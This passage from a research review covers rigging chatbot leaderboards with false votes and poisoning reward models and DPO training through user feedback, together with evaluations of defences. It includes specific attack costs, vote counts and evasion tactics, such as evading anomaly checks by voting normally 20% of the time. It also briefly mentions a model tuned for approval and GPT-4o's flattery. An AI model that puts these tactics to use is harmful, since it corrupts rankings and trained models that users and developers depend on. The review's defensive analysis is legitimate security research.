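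Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. This fits the theory, because all the honest votes help determine the same scores. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so moving a model two or three places might take up to 100,000 false votes.

Far fewer votes are enough when two models are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that flipping three votes out of 57,477, or adding nine, could change the top model. They searched for the most influential votes, and random changes of similar size barely affected the ranking. When they counted one model as overtaking another only if their 95% confidence intervals no longer overlapped, it took about 13 times as many changes on average. A handful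 of false votes would therefore be much less useful on a site that reported close models as tied.

### Recognising anonymous models

Huang and colleagues identified most of the models they tested with over 95% accuracy. They collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words used. Asking a model its name also worked well, but Arena discards votes when an answer contains the model's name.

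The 95% figure comes from tests in which half the answers came from the target model. On a site with 129 models, the target would appear in only about 1.6% of comparisons, so a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate would raise at least three false alarms for every correct detection. The simulated votes also make up about 1.6% of all comparisons, so the published counts seem to leave out votes cast after false alarms.

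Fleisig and colleagues tried to recognise models from answers to ordinary stored prompts instead of specially chosen ones. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, they calculated how likely each model was to have written the answer, and more than 80% of identifications were correct for most of these models. For three OpenAI models, they could only compare the text with a new answer from the same model, and 40% to 50% of identifications were correct. Random guessing would have achieved 25%, because the target model wrote a quarter of the test answers. On a real site with 55 models, the target model would write about 2% of the answers, so more of the identifications would be wrong. The team says its methods are good enough for vote rigging, but its main results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

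A model's developer could identify its own model more easily, either by recording every answer the model gives and looking for a match or by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The site also reveals the models' names after each vote, so any attacker can check whether a guess was right.

### Safeguards

Huang and colleagues estimated that attacking a ranking without safeguards would cost about $440, nearly all of it for collecting the answers needed to recognise models. Requiring a login and limiting the votes per account would force an attacker to obtain many accounts. Refusing repeated prompts could cost the attacker even more. If every comparison needed a new prompt and a new classifier, at about $2.20 per comparison, the attack that needed 206,000 comparisons would cost about $450,000.

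That estimate may be much too high. Min and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise 25 models, and it picked the right one nearly 80% of the time on unseen prompts. On the live site, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 out of 30 answers from each of three models. An attacker with such a classifier could use new prompts without paying to train another classifier each time.

Other safeguards look for suspicious votes or change how the site calculates scores:

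| Safeguard | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that repeatedly decline to vote | Removed about 80% of the gain from voting only for the target |
| Flag accounts with unusual preferences | Caught attackers who voted randomly on other models, but missed those who followed the public ranking |
| Discard votes for unlikely winners | The target still rose six or seven places, compared with nine or ten |
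| Give more weight to wins by strong models | Cut the largest rise from added copies from 15 places to eight, but not the average rise |

Min and colleagues found that an attacker could evade the check for unusual preferences by voting normally about 20% of the time. This lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly altered scores, so that attackers who copied the public ranking could be detected. Adding more noise to the scores caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

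Arena's rules make some attacks harder. Its current policy ranks only models listed by their original developers, which should stop outsiders from adding copies. Developers can still test several versions of an unreleased model.

### Evidence from the live site

All the changes in rank described so far come from simulations on stored votes. Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024, and Arena's staff then worked with them on the study. When the study was published in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and further tests to keep out bots.

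Some automated votes had already passed Arena's defences. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used a program on 13 October 2024 to submit 100 prompts and vote on the answers. They voted for a tie every time to avoid favouring any model. Their test does not show whether Arena counted these votes in its scores.

They also noticed that two unreleased models from one family wrote 20% of the answers. An attacker promoting a new model would therefore encounter it much more often than the usual 1% or 2% of the time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of its policy, confirms that the site may show new and leading models more often.

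The only public claim to have successfully rigged the live site appears to be an unconfirmed Reddit post by someone who said they did it to profit from bets on the ranking. Arena's operators replied that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out their votes, and promised a test showing that this kind of attack fails. The pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that the operators never said they had blocked this particular attack, though the Reddit post gave enough detail to identify it.

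Companies have gained an advantage on the live site without casting false votes. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model that reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version wrote longer, more engaging answers than the one Meta released. The site's operators said Meta seemed to have optimised the experimental version for human approval. Arena now requires developers to confirm in writing that a model listed before release is identical to the one they will release.

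*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 private versions before the launch. It argues that developers gain an unfair advantage by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Luck alone could produce a noticeable lead. If 27 equally good versions each faced equally good opponents in 1,000 comparisons, the luckiest would typically win about 53% of them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that this bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. That is true of a lead produced by luck, but new votes would not remove a bias that an attacker kept renewing.

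### What a false ranking changes

A false ranking can immediately affect a model's reputation, though it doesn't change the model itself. Hays and colleagues note that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as credible evidence of quality.

If a developer uses votes to choose which version of a model to release, false votes can change which version users get. A version with 500 wins in 1,000 comparisons would need only about 64 added false wins to raise its win rate to 53%, the same advantage the luckiest of 27 versions would get by chance.

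Votes and prompts from the site can also be used to train models. Arena shares conversations with developers to help them improve unreleased models, and publishes some of its data for researchers. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers use such data to train and test reward models. False votes could poison these models. Prompts chosen to favour one model could also bias later tests that reuse them, even if every vote on them was honest.

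## Tests of defences

No one appears to have published a test of any defence against an attacker who tries to steer a language model using only prompts and votes. Hillel and colleagues, who designed the user-only attack, tested no countermeasure and called for better cleaning of feedback data. Account limits, prompt screening and monitoring of ratings have only been proposed for chatbots, although researchers have simulated similar safeguards on leaderboards. The closest to a direct test was of trust scores. One team simulated hostile users who both wrote and labelled the text, but they trained only a small classifier. Training losses that tolerate false labels have been tested more thoroughly, but mostly against attackers who could search a whole dataset for labels to flip.

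### Limits on votes per account

If 100 false votes are enough, as in the diluted experiment by Hillel and colleagues, one person with one account could cast them all. If the developer counted only one vote per account in each round of training, the attacker would need 100 accounts.

Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what sellers charge to get a new account past the text-message check that many sites require. Over a year, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. The purchases don't always work. The researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another.

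The table applies these prices to the two estimates of how many false votes it might take to attack a product with a million honest votes. The lower estimate assumes that an attack's success depends on the number of false votes, and the higher one assumes that it depends on their share of all votes.

| False votes needed, one per account | US price | US price if only 21% of purchases work | Japanese price |
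|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $26 | $124 | $493 |
| 10,000 | $2,600 | $12,400 | $49,300 |

The averages come from social media and commercial sites, so chatbot accounts could cost more or less. They also leave out the work of making the accounts look independent. Even so, a limit of one vote per account would probably not deter anyone with a financial motive if 100 votes are enough. Counting only votes from accounts that pay $20 a month would raise the cost of 100 votes to $2,000, but the developer would lose feedback from free users.

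A strict limit also wastes honest feedback, since someone who rates 50 answers between training rounds would have 49 of them ignored. The developer could instead count one vote per account on each topic. That would still stop one account from voting 100 times for the same claim, but would keep most of the ratings from people who use the product for many things.

### Trust scores for users

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested trust scores, which give less weight to users with a poor record. They used a classifier that learns from users which messages are safe. They split the training data into parts and checked each part with a model trained on the others. If a user's labels differed from the model's too often, they dropped all of that user's examples. They also dropped the remaining users' examples whose labels differed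 from the model's.

Each training set had only 200 messages, from about 20 simulated users. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages.

| Users | No defence | Trust scores | Perfect removal of hostile examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Half give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Half mark everything as safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Half write only disguised unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

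The defence did little harm when everyone was honest, and it removed most of the damage from users who simply gave wrong labels. Against these users, it caught 83% of the hostile examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were hostile. A developer with plenty of data could tolerate losing the honest examples, but the loss could be serious on an obscure topic with few honest votes.

The users in the last row are the most like a chatbot attacker, because they choose the content and then approve it. The defence made the classifier worse against these users, probably because the model used for checking had been trained on the same poisoned data. It would then accept some of the false labels as correct and rate honest users who contradicted them as unreliable. Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 messages from the BlenderBot 3 trial and again found that looking at a user's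 whole record helped to identify bad messages. That test covered only what people wrote, since the users had not labelled the messages.

A hostile user who is always wrong can even be useful, because the developer can reverse the votes. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gave each rater k a trust value α that training adjusts along with the reward model:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k · (r(A) − r(B)))

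A positive α means that the rater tends to agree with the learned scores, a negative α means that the rater tends to disagree with them, and an α near zero means that the rater's votes are uninformative. But if every score and every α changes sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell which group is honest. Hosseini and colleagues start all the scores at zero and trust all the raters equally, so the larger group determines the signs.

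The method found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three honest raters and one hostile one, but failed in all 200 with one honest rater and three hostile ones. It succeeded about 99% of the time in tests with ten raters whenever the honest raters outnumbered the hostile ones. The team also used it to train simulated robots, but not language models.

An attacker with enough fake accounts can outnumber honest voters, at least on a particular topic. The accounts could also earn trust by voting honestly on everything else. The simulated attackers in both studies were much less careful. Hosseini and colleagues did test a rater who was hostile only some of the time, and the method gave that rater's votes little weight instead of reversing them.

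Trust scores also conflict with strict account limits, because a score needs a voting record. Suppose honest users agree with the checking model on 75% of votes and attackers on 25%. One disagreement only triples the odds that the account is hostile, while five in a row multiply them by 243. An attacker who uses each account once never builds up such a record.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is, then gives a comparison more weight in DPO when reliable raters agree on it. This method suits paid annotation, where several people judge the same pair. In a chatbot, usually only one person sees a given answer, so there are no other votes to check a false one against.

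Filtering out unreliable raters can change what a model learns even when nobody is attacking it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from existing feedback data, which reversed the majority view of whether a conversation was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many inconsistent answers are not real preferences, so the change may be an improvement. But a developer who installs such a filter for security is also choosing whose opinions the model learns from.

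### Screening prompts that dictate the answer

In the user-only attack, the prompt contains the false claim that the attacker wants the model to repeat. A developer could therefore compare each rated answer with its prompt and ignore the vote if the answer mostly repeats the prompt. Looking for particular wording in the prompt would be less reliable, since Hillel and colleagues found no significant difference in the multiple-choice results between the several phrasings they tried.

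This check seems the most promising of the untested ones, because an attacker might never get an answer worth upvoting without a prompt that supplies the claim. An attacker could still try less direct ways to get the claim into the answer, and nobody has measured how much harder that would be.

Honest users would lose some influence too. They often ask a chatbot to correct a paragraph, choose between two sentences or summarise a document, and good answers to such requests reuse much of the prompt. The developer could still use those votes to judge editing skills and exclude them only from training on factual questions. The check would also do little against a vote for insecure code, because the model may write such code without it appearing in the prompt.

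### Watching for sudden shifts in ratings

Overall approval rates are too coarse to reveal a small attack. If a product receives a million votes a week and 80% are positive, 100 false thumbs-ups would raise the approval rate by 0.002 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.04 points. On a topic that normally gets five votes a week, the same 100 votes would be obvious.

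Monitoring therefore has to follow narrow topics, but with 100,000 topics and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, staff would have about 100 false alarms to check each week. Real events also cause sudden bursts of votes, and a patient attacker can spread the votes over several months.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list feedback manipulation as one way to poison a live system. They propose keeping audit logs that link each type of attack to the records that could reveal it. Their position paper doesn't test how many attacks such logs would catch. Logs would at least let a developer trace a bad behaviour back to the votes behind it, unless the company had already separated votes from accounts for privacy.

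### Training losses that tolerate false labels

If false votes get past these checks, the training method itself may limit their effect. Most robust versions of DPO deal with honest mistakes. One of them, rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being wrong, independently of the others. It then corrects the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and ℓ(−m) for the loss with the label reversed:

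rDPO loss = ((1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

The correction has a simple effect on vote shares. If ε is 0.3, training behaves as if each observed share were

(observed share − 0.3) / 0.4

Suppose everyone prefers answer A, but 30% of the labels are wrong at random. A then gets 70% of the votes, and the formula corrects this to 100%. If an attacker instead concentrates the false labels on one topic, so that 80% of the votes on that topic favour a false answer, the formula turns the 80% into 125% and gives the true answer −25%. The correction amplifies the attack because it counts the remaining honest votes as errors.

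In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published what they believe are the first DPO methods designed to resist deliberately chosen label flips. The defender assumes that the attacker flipped at most K labels. For each pair, the defender calculates how much a flip would shift the gradient, which is the same whether or not the attacker has flipped the label. The defender then deletes the K pairs with the largest shifts, without identifying which labels are false. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

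The guarantee limits how far the gradient can be from the one that clean data would give. With N pairs in total, and δ as the largest possible shift among the pairs that remain, the distance is at most

(bias from deleting honest pairs) + K·δ / (N − K)

This holds whichever K labels the attacker flips, even if the attacker knows about the defence. It fails if the attacker flips more than K, and it applies only to log-linear models. It also doesn't cover new records, which are what a chatbot user creates.

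Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from a public dataset and flipped 30% of the labels, a share they chose as a severe stress test. For the targeted attack, they used the faster of the two search methods from their earlier paper. The table shows how far each trained model ended up from one trained on clean data, averaged over many prompts. The "pull" is a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

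| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Deleting K pairs | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Pull only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Deleting K pairs, with the pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones, where it did nearly four times as badly as no defence.

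Deleting pairs worked very well in the third column, but there the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs that the defence deletes. Against the targeted attack, the defence deleted 48,000 pairs but only 42% of the flipped ones. This reduced the false share from 30% to about 25%, and the result was slightly worse than with no defence. Most of the protection in the last row comes from the pull, which makes the model learn less from all votes, honest or false.

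The zeros in the first column also depend on the defender knowing that there is no attack. A defender who wrongly expected 30% false labels and deleted that many honest pairs would end up at 0.018, or 0.007 with the softer version.

These defences are poorly suited to small attacks. In further tests on three datasets with 5% of labels flipped, deleting pairs and adding the pull left the model at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. The diluted user-only attack was smaller still, at about 1% of the data. The distance is also averaged over many prompts, so a false claim about one obscure topic would barely change it.

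In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a system that learns while it collects feedback. Their defence raises the estimated reward of the available options, so that the system keeps trying good ones that an attacker has voted down. They prove that it withstands any attacker who can alter no more than a fixed number of votes, and simulations agree. The size of the increase depends on that number, which a chatbot company wouldn't know. Too large an increase would presumably mean showing users more bad answers.

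### Rewarding truthful feedback

Another approach removes the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier proposals to pay people so that honest answers earn the most. In a related system by Hao and Duan, people give feedback in turn and the developer takes a weighted average of their answers.

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. The 2025 paper proves that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method does k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of people giving feedback. The paper therefore proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof. This method estimates each person's preferences separately and combines them using a median, which a few extreme reports can't move far. With enough people and suitable data, the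 resulting policy approaches the best possible one.

Chatbot votes don't fit these assumptions well. Few users vote often enough for a developer to estimate their individual preferences, and a median fails if most of the accounts belong to one person. A small payment for honesty would also do little to sway someone who expects to profit from a false claim. Even a strategyproof method would only stop people from misreporting what they want, so an attacker who sincerely wants the model to repeat a falsehood could still vote for it truthfully.

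### Behaviour tests before release

The last chance to catch an attack is to test the finished model. OpenAI did this before the GPT-4o release but did not catch the model's flattery. General tests would probably not reveal planted claims either. When Hillel and colleagues planted falsehoods by editing the training data directly, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

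The form of the questions also affects whether a test detects planted facts. The false facts planted by the user-only attack showed up mainly in multiple-choice answers, so a developer who asked only open-ended questions could have missed them.

Random testing is unlikely to find a narrow target. If the attacker has changed the model's answers on one topic out of 100,000, checking 1,000 topics at random gives a 1% chance of including it. The developer can do much better by comparing the old and new models on topics that received an unusual number of votes. Asking each version 430 questions on each of 100 suspicious topics would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in how often a planted answer appears. That would take 86,000 automated questions, which a large company could easily afford. No published work appears to have tried this against false votes.

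### Detecting attackers who query the model

An attacker who searches for a decision boundary usually sends many nearly identical inputs. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing a compressed version of each account's past queries. If a new image is too close to many earlier ones, the system flags the account. An attacker can weaken this defence by spreading the queries over several accounts.

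Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) built *Blacklight*, a defence that reduces each image to a short set of fingerprints, compares them with those of recent queries from every account, and rejects close matches. It detected all the attacks they tried, usually after a handful of queries.

Those attacks did not adapt well enough to the defence. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) modified existing attacks to adjust their queries when the system rejected them. Against several such defences, including Blacklight, the success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% in many tests. Detection can still make an attack slower and more expensive, particularly if each flagged query could get an account suspended. But the newest attacks on image services need so few queries that the defence has little query history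 to examine.

Similarity checks are even less useful against someone copying a judge, because that attacker picks answers unlike the ones already scored. A developer would have to look for other signs, such as an account that sends thousands of grading tasks and little else. But companies that legitimately use a model to grade work would look much the same.

Each query in a comparison attack on images contains two nearly identical pictures, which the developer can detect without looking at earlier queries. The model could refuse to choose when the difference is too small for a person to see. This would rarely inconvenience honest users, though it would block some technical uses, such as comparing image-compression settings. A similar rule for text would be more disruptive, because writers often want help choosing between two versions of a sentence that differ by a word.

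A developer could also answer some close comparisons at random. If the model were otherwise always right, replacing 60% of the answers with coin flips would make 30% of them wrong. In theory, the attacker would then need about eight times as many queries, but honest users would get a useless answer 60% of the time.
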